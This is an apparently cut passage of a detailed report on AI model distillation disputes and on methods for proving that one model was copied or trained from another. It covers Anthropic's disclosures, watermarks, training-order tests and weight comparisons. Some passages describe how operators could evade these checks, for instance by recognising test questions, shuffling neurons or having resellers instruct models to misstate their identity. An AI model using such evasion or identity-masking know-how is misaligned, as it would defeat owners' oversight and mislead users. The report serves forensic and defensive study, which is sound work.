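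| Xiaomi | not named | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not named | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | not named | no count |

The two Alibaba figures both include May 1 to June 5, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic counted the same way each time, the total from April 22 to the end of July is between 151 million and about 180 million. At least 122 million of those exchanges came after June 5, an average of more than 2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day in the period the letter describes. Either Alibaba greatly increased its use of Claude after that period, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed. Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, which would fit a sharp increase.

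The account totals are harder to reconcile. The June letter gives almost 25,000. In September, Anthropic described two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000, but did not give the size of the second. It also said that more than 3,500 accounts produced the traffic at its peak. It did not explain how these figures relate to the 25,000.

DeepSeek's total rose from 150,000 to 12.1 million, but the February post does not give the period for the smaller figure, so we cannot calculate a rate of growth. The later figure may also include relayed customer requests. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot presented Claude's answers as Kimi's and saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training. Anthropic did not say how large that portion was, or how many of the 23 million exchanges were relayed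 requests.

Also, not every exchange produces a new training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude, partly to improve them as training data and partly to have Claude judge the answers. Both are uses of a rival's model in training, but they yield fewer new samples of Claude's reasoning than the number of requests.

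### What OpenAI and Google found

In autumn 2024, before Anthropic's first disclosure, Microsoft's security team noticed accounts pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to The Decoder. Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts, which they thought might be linked to DeepSeek.

OpenAI made a firmer accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026. A Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026) describes the memo. OpenAI said an internal review had found accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reaching its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from. The company said DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect the answers automatically, and that it had found networks of unauthorised resellers. It linked most of the distillation on its platform to China and some to Russia.

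Mahmood quotes further passages from the memo, in which OpenAI reported activity consistent with distillation by several large Chinese developers and some university laboratories. OpenAI said they were using its models to filter training data and replace human feedback, as well as to write answers. Neither description of the memo gives the number of exchanges or user accounts involved, so readers can't compare the scale with what Anthropic reported. Automated collection is also normal for an API, so the evidence against DeepSeek rests more on its employees' efforts to hide where their requests came from.

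Google published its findings the same day. It described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning in the user's language. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, but did not name a laboratory. It also said it had seen no direct attacks on its frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

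Google's case shows that a provider can protect its reasoning traces when it sees suspicious prompts, even if it doesn't know who sent them. Before publicly accusing a particular company, it must also trace the prompts to that company, which takes longer. A mistaken attribution harms the accused company and the provider's customers.

### What the records cannot show

A provider's records, like Alder's logs, normally show that someone accessed a model and collected its outputs, but not that they trained on them. In September, however, Anthropic said that Alibaba had turned Claude's reasoning into training data and used it for versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Anthropic did not explain how it knew, but one possible source is the text of other prompts. It says that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal systems for building models, and that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company,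 used Claude to write a distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. An engineer who asks Claude to repair a training script may paste in the script, along with file names and a description of the data.

Material like that would be much stronger evidence of training than any count of exchanges, because it would come from inside the accused company. But a script shows only what an engineer was trying to do, and the company may have released a model from a different training run.

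The September case against MiniMax depends more on inference. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and concludes that the purpose was to collect exchanges for training. That would explain why MiniMax left its own models off the service and hid its ownership. But Uren describes reselling American models in China as profitable, so MiniMax could have run the service for profit even if it never trained on the exchanges.

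A company also cannot tell from its records how much distillation improved a model. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it published no results with that statement. Toner told senators that it is unclear from public information how much distillation has helped Chinese developers.

A laboratory could have distilled a company's model even if the company's records show no suspicious traffic. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people might be ordinary users who did not know that an intermediary was saving and selling their conversations. Anthropic's records would then show a programmer asking for help, with nothing to connect the request to SenseTime. Some distillation traffic also reaches Claude through other companies' cloud platforms,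 so Anthropic may need those companies' help to trace it.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic has published totals, descriptions and a few sample prompts, but not the accounts, the metadata or the rules it used to separate one customer's requests from another's. Elsewhere in the September report, it listed web domains and a network address linked to a group of deceptive dating apps, which lets other investigators look for the same operation. It gave no such list for the seven laboratories. Publishing those details has risks, because the records contain other people's conversations and a full account of the method would help distillers avoid detection. But without them, readers have to trust a company that competes with the laboratories it accuses. Anthropic also has a policy position to defend, and in February it presented its findings as support for US export controls on chips.

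Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. Neither point addresses the claim about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. But an innocent laboratory might struggle to give a better answer, because it would need to know which accounts and prompts Anthropic meant before it could show that an employee was using Claude privately or that another customer of the same proxy service had sent the prompts.

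## Can a model's answers reveal what it was trained on?

A company's records cannot show whether a rival trained on its model's answers, but anyone can usually question the rival's finished model. There are several ways to test its replies for traces of another model. The weakest test is to ask the model its name, while the strongest tests rely on something the other model's owner recorded or planted in advance.

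The tests check whether a suspect model is a copy or a student of another model. A copy is made by altering another developer's weights through further training, merging or compression. A student is trained on the other model's answers. A copy starts with everything in the original weights, including quirks that rarely show in conversation, while a student learns only what the other model's answers conveyed. Copying is therefore easier to detect, and a test that detects copies may miss students entirely.

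### Models that give the wrong name

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) gives an example in which DeepSeek-V3, when asked which model it was, replied that it was called ChatGPT. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a much newer DeepSeek model still called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

A model that calls itself ChatGPT could have picked up the name from the web, even if its developer never sent OpenAI a prompt. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online since late 2022, so a model trained on web pages learns that AI assistants usually answer "ChatGPT" when asked their name.

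Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tested for this more systematically. They started with 50 prompts about a model's name, makers and location, and used a program that keeps rewriting prompts until a model misidentifies itself. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another known model in about a quarter of attempts. The figure fell to 7% when the researchers excluded prompts containing identity-related words, so the prompts may have suggested many of the false claims.

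Lee and colleagues also compared base models, which have had only the first stage of training on vast amounts of text, with versions tuned for conversation. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.211 and the tuned version scored zero. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.288 to 0.082. Lee and colleagues interpret the higher base scores as a sign of more distillation. Web text explains the scores at least as well, since it makes up most of a base model's training data and Meta's model had the highest score in the comparison. Because tuning lowered the scores, a model that gives its own name correctly may still have been trained on a rival's answers.

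Lee and colleagues also found that Alibaba's Qwen-Max often referred to Claude, while the company's Qwen 2.5 models mostly referred to GPT. This difference is harder to attribute to web text, because there was probably far less Claude text than ChatGPT text online at the time. It may come from the data Alibaba used for tuning, which would be a reason to investigate Qwen-Max, but the researchers did not look for the source.

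A model's operator can also change the name the model gives for itself. In Tian's experiments, a standing instruction of the kind resellers use made every model give the name of whichever model the customer had ordered. Tian concludes that models' statements about their identity are "useless in either direction".

### Style and similarity

Models have recognisable styles. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles* describes a classifier that identified, with 97% accuracy, which of five models had written a text. The researchers were right only 60% to 70% of the time when choosing between two models.

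In March 2025, Copyleaks (2025), which sells software for detecting AI-written text, announced that 74.2% of texts from DeepSeek's R1 model matched OpenAI's style. It had trained three classifiers on texts from four model families (Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's) and counted a match only when all three agreed. It reported that 99.88% of matches were correct and that the false positive rate was 0.04%.

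Those error rates measure mistakes in identifying who wrote a text. They do not measure how likely it is that a model with an OpenAI-like style was never trained on OpenAI's answers. To estimate that, Copyleaks would have needed many models with known training histories, some distilled from OpenAI's models and some not.

The result for the announcement's one comparison model, Microsoft's Phi-4, counts against the method. The three classifiers disagreed on 99.3% of Phi-4's texts, and Copyleaks took this as confirmation that Microsoft had trained the model independently. But Microsoft's technical report says that AI-written text made up the bulk of Phi-4's training data and names OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model's teacher, so the method apparently missed this connection.

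Copyleaks' result also depends on the four model families its classifiers could choose from. DeepSeek wasn't one of them, so the result means that OpenAI's style was the closest of the four for most texts. The Carnegie Mellon study included DeepSeek among its five options, and its classifier could nearly always tell DeepSeek's texts from ChatGPT's. In Windows Central's *Is DeepSeek AI a brand new secondhand ChatGPT?*, Copyleaks said that its research covered only writing style and that DeepSeek's training data needed further investigation. That description is fair and much more cautious than the original announcement, which linked possible distillation to a $593 billion fall in Nvidia's market value.

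Other comparisons from early 2025 gave different answers. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs*, gave five models two labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a person or an AI had written a short text. They found DeepSeek's output most similar to Gemini's and Claude's. Models can agree on labels without sharing a style, so the two results can both be true, but then neither shows which model's output DeepSeek was trained on.

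Lee and colleagues also measured how closely models' answers resembled GPT-4o's. They collected answers to general, mathematical and conversational prompts, and had a language model rate each answer's similarity in style, logic and content from 1 to 5. Some of their scores appear below, along with the similarity in two-word sequences.

| Model | Rated similarity to GPT-4o | Two-word similarity |
|---|---|---|
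| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 | 0.189 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.898 | 0.244 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 0.252 |
| An earlier GPT-4o | 4.240 | 0.269 |

By the first measure, DeepSeek-V3 is nearly as close to GPT-4o as an earlier version of GPT-4o is. By the second, DeepSeek-V3 is less close to GPT-4o than Mistral's model is, and Phi-4 is the closest. Copyleaks found no resemblance between Phi-4 and any known model.

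To check the rating, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their own test data. Its score on the general prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three, which shows that distillation raises similarity. A high score doesn't prove distillation, though, because two developers who train on the same web pages and textbooks, and reward the same sort of clear, well-organised answer, will also end up with similar models. The study doesn't report p-values, which would give the chance of a result at least this extreme if the two models were unrelated.

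A similarity test that gives p-values can still lead someone to accuse an innocent developer with great confidence. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tried an existing test on two small research models from the Pythia family, which were trained separately on nearly the same text. The two models gave matching output 79.8% of the time, while one of them matched a fine-tuned copy of itself only 77.1% of the time. The test gave a p-value of about 1 in 100,000 for the two separately trained models, which wrongly indicated that one was derived from the other.

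A model's style also depends on the conversation. Tian had DeepSeek take over conversations that Claude Sonnet had begun. DeepSeek imitated the style of the earlier turns, and a classifier's success at spotting the switch fell from 97% to 72%. Tian also used random-number questions, such as asking a model to pick a digit, and compared each model's answers in long conversations with its own answers in fresh ones. This test wrongly indicated a different model in 28% of the long conversations with Sonnet and in all of those with Google's Gemma. A fair comparison therefore needs the same prompts and the same preceding text for both models.

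### Tests that detect copies

If the suspected model's weights are public, an investigator can compare them directly with those of the original model. The next two tests are for cases where the investigator can only send the model prompts and read its answers.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. It selects questions on which the original model confidently picks the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and on which unrelated models rarely make that mistake. It then tests the suspected copy on these questions. In one demonstration with 40 such questions, a tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave the original's answer to 39, and an unrelated model to 10. With randomly chosen questions, the gap was much smaller, 32 against 21.

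Zhang and colleagues count two models as related if they are the same or one derives from the other. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Across another 1,260 pairs, in which the researchers varied the operator's setup of the model, it detected 93.5%. A student model could in principle also learn its teacher's mistakes, so a match wouldn't always be enough to tell a copy from a student.

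Stemma assumes that the suspect's operator does not try to evade it, which is a big assumption in a dispute over theft. An operator that recognised the questions could change the answers or pass those questions to a different model. Tian found that a simple classifier could recognise 98% of test questions of several common kinds while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary requests. Tian did not test Stemma's questions, but a long run of multiple-choice questions would not be hard to notice.

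Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of innocent similarity by using the order in which the original model saw its training data. Models remember recent training examples slightly better than old ones. Suppose that Alder, the invented company from earlier, has also published an open-weight model, and suspects that Birch's new chatbot is a fine-tuned copy of it. Alder needs a record of its training order, and it must have shuffled the data at random before training, as most developers do. It then takes these steps:

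1. It picks a random sample of passages from its training data and notes the position $t_i$ at which its own model saw each passage $x_i$.
2. It measures the probability $p_B(x_i)$ that Birch's model gives to each passage.
3. It divides this by the probability $p_0(x_i)$ from a reference model that it knows to be unrelated, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.
4. It calculates how closely the ranking of the passages by this ratio follows their ranking by position.

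The result is Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing to do with each other:

$$\phi = \rho\left(\left\{\log \frac{p_B(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}\right\},\ \{t_i\}\right)$$

If Birch trained its model independently, any correlation with Alder's random order is due to chance, and a typical chance correlation over $n$ passages is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The real correlations are small, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the sample has to be large. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages is no bigger than a typical chance result, with a p-value of about 0.16. Over a million passages, the same correlation is ten times the typical chance result, and the p-value is below $10^{-22}$.

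This calculation holds even if Birch trained on exactly the same web pages, because it would have used them in a different order. The method correctly handles the two Pythia models that fooled the similarity test. It also revealed a labelling error for one published Pythia model, which matched the training order of a different dataset from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of about $10^{-60}$.

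Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on more than 40 fine-tuned models and got a p-value of $10^{-8}$ or lower for all but six. They used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens each for Pythia models, and a million or more for OLMo, another open family. The test still worked on an OLMo model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, where 256 million tokens of queries gave a p-value below $10^{-4}$. The three clearest failures were models whose fine-tuning had made them much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a thief could evade the test this way but would be left with a worse model.

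If an API hides the probabilities, the tester can give the suspect model the start of a passage and check whether it writes the correct next token. With a single try on each of 3 million passages, this gave a p-value of 0.00016. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that testing a commercial model through its API would cost about $179 at May 2025 prices.

The tests covered only models built from the owner's weights, including fine-tuned, merged and further-trained ones. They did not include distilled students, and the method would probably miss most of those because a student is never trained on the teacher's training passages in their original order.

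### Marks planted in advance

An owner can catch student models by marking the text they learn from. When a model writes, several next tokens are usually acceptable, and the software picks one at random. A watermarking system picks using numbers calculated from a secret key and the previous few tokens. The text looks ordinary, but anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and find that the model chose high-numbered tokens more often than expected by chance. A watermark can leave the answers just as useful for training, unlike methods that spoil them for that purpose.

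A student model trained on enough watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the tokens the watermark favours. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues called such models "radioactive" and detected them by counting favoured tokens where the student's text repeated short sequences from the watermarked text.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta, developed a more sensitive test. They collect the suspect's answers and calculate how a small separate model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. They do the same for teacher text written with the real key and with 999 decoy keys, and remove the patterns that unmarked models have in common. Then they rank the keys by how well each one's pattern matches the suspect's:

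$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key}}{1{,}000}$$

If the real key beats every decoy, the p-value is 0.001. The researchers distilled 1,200 student models from one teacher model, using mathematical reasoning traces. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test caught 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one previous token and 45% when it depended on three. The 2024 method caught 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

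These rates depend heavily on the tester choosing the right subject. With the three-token watermark and a false positive rate of 1%, the same 100 mathematics students gave these results:

| Subject of the test questions | Students detected |
|---|---|
| New questions from the mathematics collection used for distillation | 83% |
| A different collection of competition mathematics | 38% |
| School arithmetic | 10% |
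| Programming | 4% |
| General conversation | 1% |

The test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the student's fine-tuning examples carried the watermark. Further fine-tuning on unmarked text cut the detection rate to between 1% and 4% at the same settings, but reinforcement learning (training by reward) left it above 90%. As Lambert noted, large laboratories do much more training after distillation, so the detection rate for a commercial model could be well below the main reported figures.

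The false positive rate is also an average over many possible keys, but an owner normally has only one. At a nominal rate of 5%, the typical key flagged 4.3% of innocent cases, but the worst flagged up to 26%. An owner should therefore test its key on models it knows are innocent before accusing anyone.

Two other methods plant the mark in the model's weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, present PROSE, which fine-tunes a model to build its conclusions on one subject, such as medical diagnosis, around a private set of sentence meanings. The wording can vary while the underlying structure stays the same. To test a suspect, the owner asks 100 new questions on that subject and counts the conclusions that fit. Unmarked models should fit by accident at most 2.95% of the time, and the researchers allow a wide margin above that to keep false accusations below 1 in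 1,000:

$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\frac{100}{2}\ln 1{,}000} \approx 21.5$$

This gives a threshold of 22. PROSE identified the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and condition and flagged none of the unmarked models. It also detected a student when only 5% of its distillation data came from the marked subject. The models were small, with up to about 7 billion weights. The calculation also assumes that accidental fits occur independently. A match could mean that a model is either a copy of the marked model or a student distilled from it.

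te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, designed their mark for stolen weights. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. The owner trains a few secretly chosen experts to favour tokens from a secret list. To test a text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model, finds where those experts would have acted, and checks whether listed tokens follow too often.

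Across eight models, the method detected an average of 92.5% of marked text at a false positive rate of 1%. After the thief fine-tuned the stolen model for 1,000 steps, the detection rate was between 60.4% and 65.5%. For conventional models distilled from the stolen one, it was between 79.2% and 81.1%. These distilled models learned from a model the thief already held, so the result is less direct evidence of how well the method would work against a customer who collects answers through an API.

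### Testing many models

A test with a low false positive rate will still produce false accusations if the owner uses it often enough. Suppose an owner tests 100 innocent models and accuses the developer of any model with a p-value of 0.01 or less. On average, the owner will make one false accusation. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, about 63%.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests:

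$$\frac{0.01}{100} = 0.0001$$

With this threshold, the chance of falsely accusing at least one of the 100 models is at most 1%. The owner has to count every test. If it tests each model on five subjects, it has run 500 tests and needs a threshold of 0.00002.

Most of Kuditipudi and colleagues' results would easily pass after a correction for trying 100 models, since even 100 times $10^{-8}$ is one in a million. The test in *Watermark Basins* could not pass with 999 decoys, because its lowest possible p-value is 0.001, which the correction raises to 0.1. It would need 9,999 decoys. Preparing 1,000 keys took around 450 hours on a single graphics processor, so preparing 10,000 would take about 4,500 hours. Readers cannot make the correction if an accuser announces its best match without saying how many models it tried.

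### What strong evidence would look like

A very low p-value from the training-order test would be strong evidence that a suspect model is a copy, provided an outsider could check the order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to disclose all its data could reveal the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.

To use a watermark to test whether a rival has trained on a model's answers, the model's owner would have to add the watermark before the rival collected the answers. The owner could give the watermark's key to an independent tester at that point, so that nobody could accuse it of choosing a key to fit the suspect. The tester would examine the suspect model alongside many innocent ones, including the rival's earlier releases, and publish the number of tests. A low p-value, corrected for the number of tests, would then show that the suspect had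 trained on watermarked text. The owner's logs could help show how the rival got that text.

Stray web pages would be unlikely to explain such a match, because the *Watermark Basins* test fails when marked text is a small share of the training examples. Transcripts bought from a data vendor could more plausibly explain it. The match also would not show that the marked text improved the model or that using it broke a rule.

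Public accusations have rarely included this kind of evidence, partly because watermarking began too late. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026, but the exchanges it counted in its three disclosures took place before then. The training-order test doesn't apply to those accusations either, because they allege distillation, not the copying of weights. Developers also have reasons to keep their training data and watermark keys private, since the data can expose them to copyright claims and a published key would help distillers remove the watermark. Anyone can ask a chatbot its name or run a style classifier without others' cooperation, which helps explain why these tests have been the most public evidence even though they are the weakest.

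## What can a comparison of two sets of weights prove?

An investigator who has both weights files can compare the numbers directly. A close match can show that one model is a further-trained, pruned or merged version of the other, or that both come from a common ancestor. The comparison cannot show that a developer trained a new model on the answers of another developer's model, because a new model that starts from its own random weights does not take on the other model's weights through this training.

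Outsiders can often run this comparison because many developers publish their weights. A company with secret weights can also privately compare them with a rival's published model. If the rival offers only an API, the company has to test the answers of the rival's model instead, for example with the training-order method of Kuditipudi and colleagues.

### Why separately trained models have different weights

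A developer begins by setting a model's weights to small random numbers. Training gradually adjusts them, using data that is usually shuffled. Many different sets of weights work about equally well, so two developers who start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they use the same design and data.

One reason is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Many language models contain layers of this form:

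$$f(x) = D\left(\sigma(Gx) \odot (Ux)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers entering the layer. The matrices $G$ and $U$ each have one row of weights per neuron, and $D$ has one column per neuron. Each neuron calculates one number from $x$ with its row of $G$ and another with its row of $U$. It applies a fixed function $\sigma$ to the first and multiplies the result by the second ($\odot$). $D$ then forms weighted sums of these products over all the neurons.

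A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so someone could swap neuron 5 with neuron 900 in all three matrices without changing the layer's output. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of these layers, and the number of possible orders has more than 53,000 digits.

The random starting values largely determine which neuron performs which function, and further training tends to preserve this arrangement. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, give a mathematical reason why training similarly preserves the orientation of a model's internal coordinates. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is zero in any direction that leaves the model's output unchanged. The argument is not exact for AdamW, a common training algorithm, but they still found strong matches after training with AdamW on trillions of additional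 tokens.

They also tested whether shared data could produce a match by training four small models, one for each combination of two random starts and two datasets. Models with the same start matched even though their data differed, while models with the same data and different starts did not. This matters in a theft dispute because rivals often train on the same web pages. It also means that two developers' models would match without any copying if the developers happened to use the same random start, the same software settings and a very similar design.

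### From a match to a p-value

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned the arbitrary order of neurons into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. To test it on models A and B, an investigator does the following:

1. Measure the distance between A's weights and B's, with the neurons in their original order.
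2. Shuffle A's neurons at random, in a way that leaves A's answers unchanged, and measure the distance again.
3. Repeat the shuffle $T$ times and count how many shuffled versions are at least as close to B as the original was.

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled versions at least as close}}{T + 1}$$

If A and B are independent, A's neurons were as likely to end up in any of the shuffled orders as in the original one, so the original distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the shuffled ones. If B descends from A, the original order fits B much better than any shuffle does.

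Suppose Alder compares its open-weight model with one that Birch has published. The distance between them is 40, and after 99 shuffles the distances all lie between 96 and 101. No shuffled version is as close as the original, so the p-value is $1/100$, or 0.01. An exact copy would also give 0.01, because that is the lowest value 99 shuffles can produce. If four shuffled versions had been at least as close as the original, the p-value would have been 0.05.

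Correcting for a search through many models takes far more shuffles. To keep the overall risk of a false accusation at 1% across 210 comparisons, Alder would need at least 20,999 shuffles for each comparison.

Zhu and colleagues avoid most of that computation with a second statistic. For each layer, they pair each neuron in A with one in B so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They then check whether the pairs follow the original order, with neuron 1 matched to neuron 1 and so on. This gives a p-value for each layer, and they combine the p-values with a standard formula, Fisher's method. If 32 layers each gave 0.01, the combined p-value would be below $10^{-30}$.

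They tried the tests on 21 public models with the same design as Llama 7B, which make 210 pairs. Public documentation showed that 69 pairs were related and 141 were independent. Every related pair gave a tiny p-value with the second statistic. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relationship | Distance test, 99 shuffles | Neuron matching |
|---|---|---|---|
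| Original LLaMA 7B | separate training | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | separate training | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | separate training | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | fine-tuned from Llama 2 | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ |
| Llemma 7B | 750 billion more tokens of training | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ |

Comparing the models' outputs would have been misleading. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities were further from Llama 2's than those of Amber, an independent model. Zhang and Goldstein found a similar problem with a method that compares models' internal activity. It gave two unrelated models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, similarity scores above 0.8 in some early layers.

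Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same dataset, with different starting values and data orders. They compared the models at four points in training, and none of their tests gave a p-value below 0.027, which is unremarkable as the lowest of so many results. By contrast, a test based on models' answers had wrongly indicated that two separately trained Pythia models were related.

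Mistral's chief executive had said that the leaked miqu model was a retrained Llama 2, and the same method confirms that its weights originally came from Llama 2. The neuron-matching test gave a p-value below $10^{-307}$ for miqu and the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, compared with 0.571 for the newer Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 2. The test doesn't show who leaked the file.

None of these results shows which model came first. Two models separately derived from a third will also match. The investigator needs release dates, training records or other evidence to work out which model, if either, was derived from the other.

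### A version that survives reordering and retraining

A thief could defeat both tests by shuffling the copied model's neurons. The copy would work exactly as before, but its neuron 12 would no longer correspond to the original's neuron 12.

Zhu and colleagues designed another test for this case. In the layers described above, a thief who moves a neuron's row in $G$ must move its row in $U$ to the same place, or the layer will stop working properly. The investigator runs the same text through both models and pairs each neuron in one with a neuron in the other, first using only $G$'s outputs and then using only $U$'s. The two pairings agree if one model is a shuffled copy of the other, because both recover the same shuffle, but would agree only by chance if the models are unrelated.

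This version has no proof that its results are exact p-values, and Zhu and colleagues only conjecture that a thief must move the rows together. But on real models, the results for the 141 independent pairs spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should, and the results for every related pair were below $10^{-307}$.

The researchers then imitated a more determined thief. They replaced the neurons in one layer of Vicuna, which descends from Llama 2, with twice as many new ones, starting from random weights. They trained the new layer for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old layer's outputs. They repeated this separately for each of the 32 layers, and the replacement still matched Llama 2 every time. A thief who replaced all the layers at once might be more likely to avoid a match, since the experiment changed only one layer at a time.

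### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

The Llama3-V dispute of 2024 shows how much investigators can establish without a formal test. Siddharth Sharma and Aksh Garg, both Stanford students, and Mustafa Aljadery, a University of Southern California graduate, announced the model online on May 29, according to China Daily. Chinese internet users soon noticed that the model, which could interpret images as well as text, resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest.

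On the Chinese model's Hugging Face page, a user called pzc163 accused the Llama3-V team of theft, pointing out that the two models had the same structure and the same code with the variables renamed. The models also shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), including new special tokens that the MiniCPM team had defined. The Llama3-V team said it had taken the tokenizer from an older MiniCPM model, but pzc163 found that the older model's tokenizer file was different.

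OpenBMB, the group that publishes MiniCPM, replied to pzc163 with its own investigation. It found that the Llama3-V weights ran in MiniCPM's code once the parameter names were changed. This showed that the two models shared a design, but a separately trained model with the same design could run in that code too.

Llama3-V and MiniCPM also read ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo in similar ways, which was harder to explain. OpenBMB had trained MiniCPM to read them using scans that its team had labelled and not yet released. It used 1,000 of these scans to test several models built on Llama 3. Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer 87% of the time, while no other pair of models had any answers in common. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, and they had 182 mistakes in common.

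This result practically rules out coincidence, because Llama3-V's developers could not have found the training images online. It doesn't rule out that they collected other bamboo images and trained their model on MiniCPM's answers. The weights make that explanation much less likely, because the differences between the two sets looked like random noise added to a copy. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reported that these differences averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014.

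Whether that difference is small depends on the size of the weights. If both models' weights had a standard deviation of 0.02, a common setting at the start of training, two independent sets would differ by about 0.028, twenty times the reported figure. OpenBMB also ran a useful control by adding noise to a copy of MiniCPM and testing it on the bamboo characters. The copy's results were nearly identical to Llama3-V's.

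Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reported that Sharma and Garg apologised on June 3 and admitted that they had failed to credit the Chinese researchers. They also acknowledged that "our architecture is very similar", according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. The team took down its references to Llama3-V. These admissions fell short of the charge that they had copied weights, for which OpenBMB's tests and the reported weight differences remain the main evidence. Because MiniCPM's weights were already public, no secret files were lost, and the dispute was about credit and honesty.

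### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

The accusation against Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE led to a longer argument because Huawei denied it and the first published evidence was a single correlation. On July 4, 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged on GitHub that Huawei had built the model, which has 72 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts design, by upcycling Alibaba's smaller, open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying a trained model's weights into a larger design and continuing training, which costs less than training from scratch.

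The group's paper lists six authors, but press reports treated the source as anonymous. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Anyone with both sets of weights can repeat the calculation, regardless of who wrote the paper.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, looked at four matrices in each layer's attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another. These are the query, key, value and output matrices. For each matrix $M_l$ in layer $l$, they calculated how widely its weights were spread:

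$$\sigma_l = \operatorname{std}(M_l)$$

This gives a curve for each type of matrix, with one point per layer. After putting the curves on a common scale, they measured the correlation between the two models' curves:

| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models and found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for most pairs, and between 0.4 and 0.9 within the Qwen family. They also showed that several models with documented parents had nearly the same curves as those parents, including Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller model.

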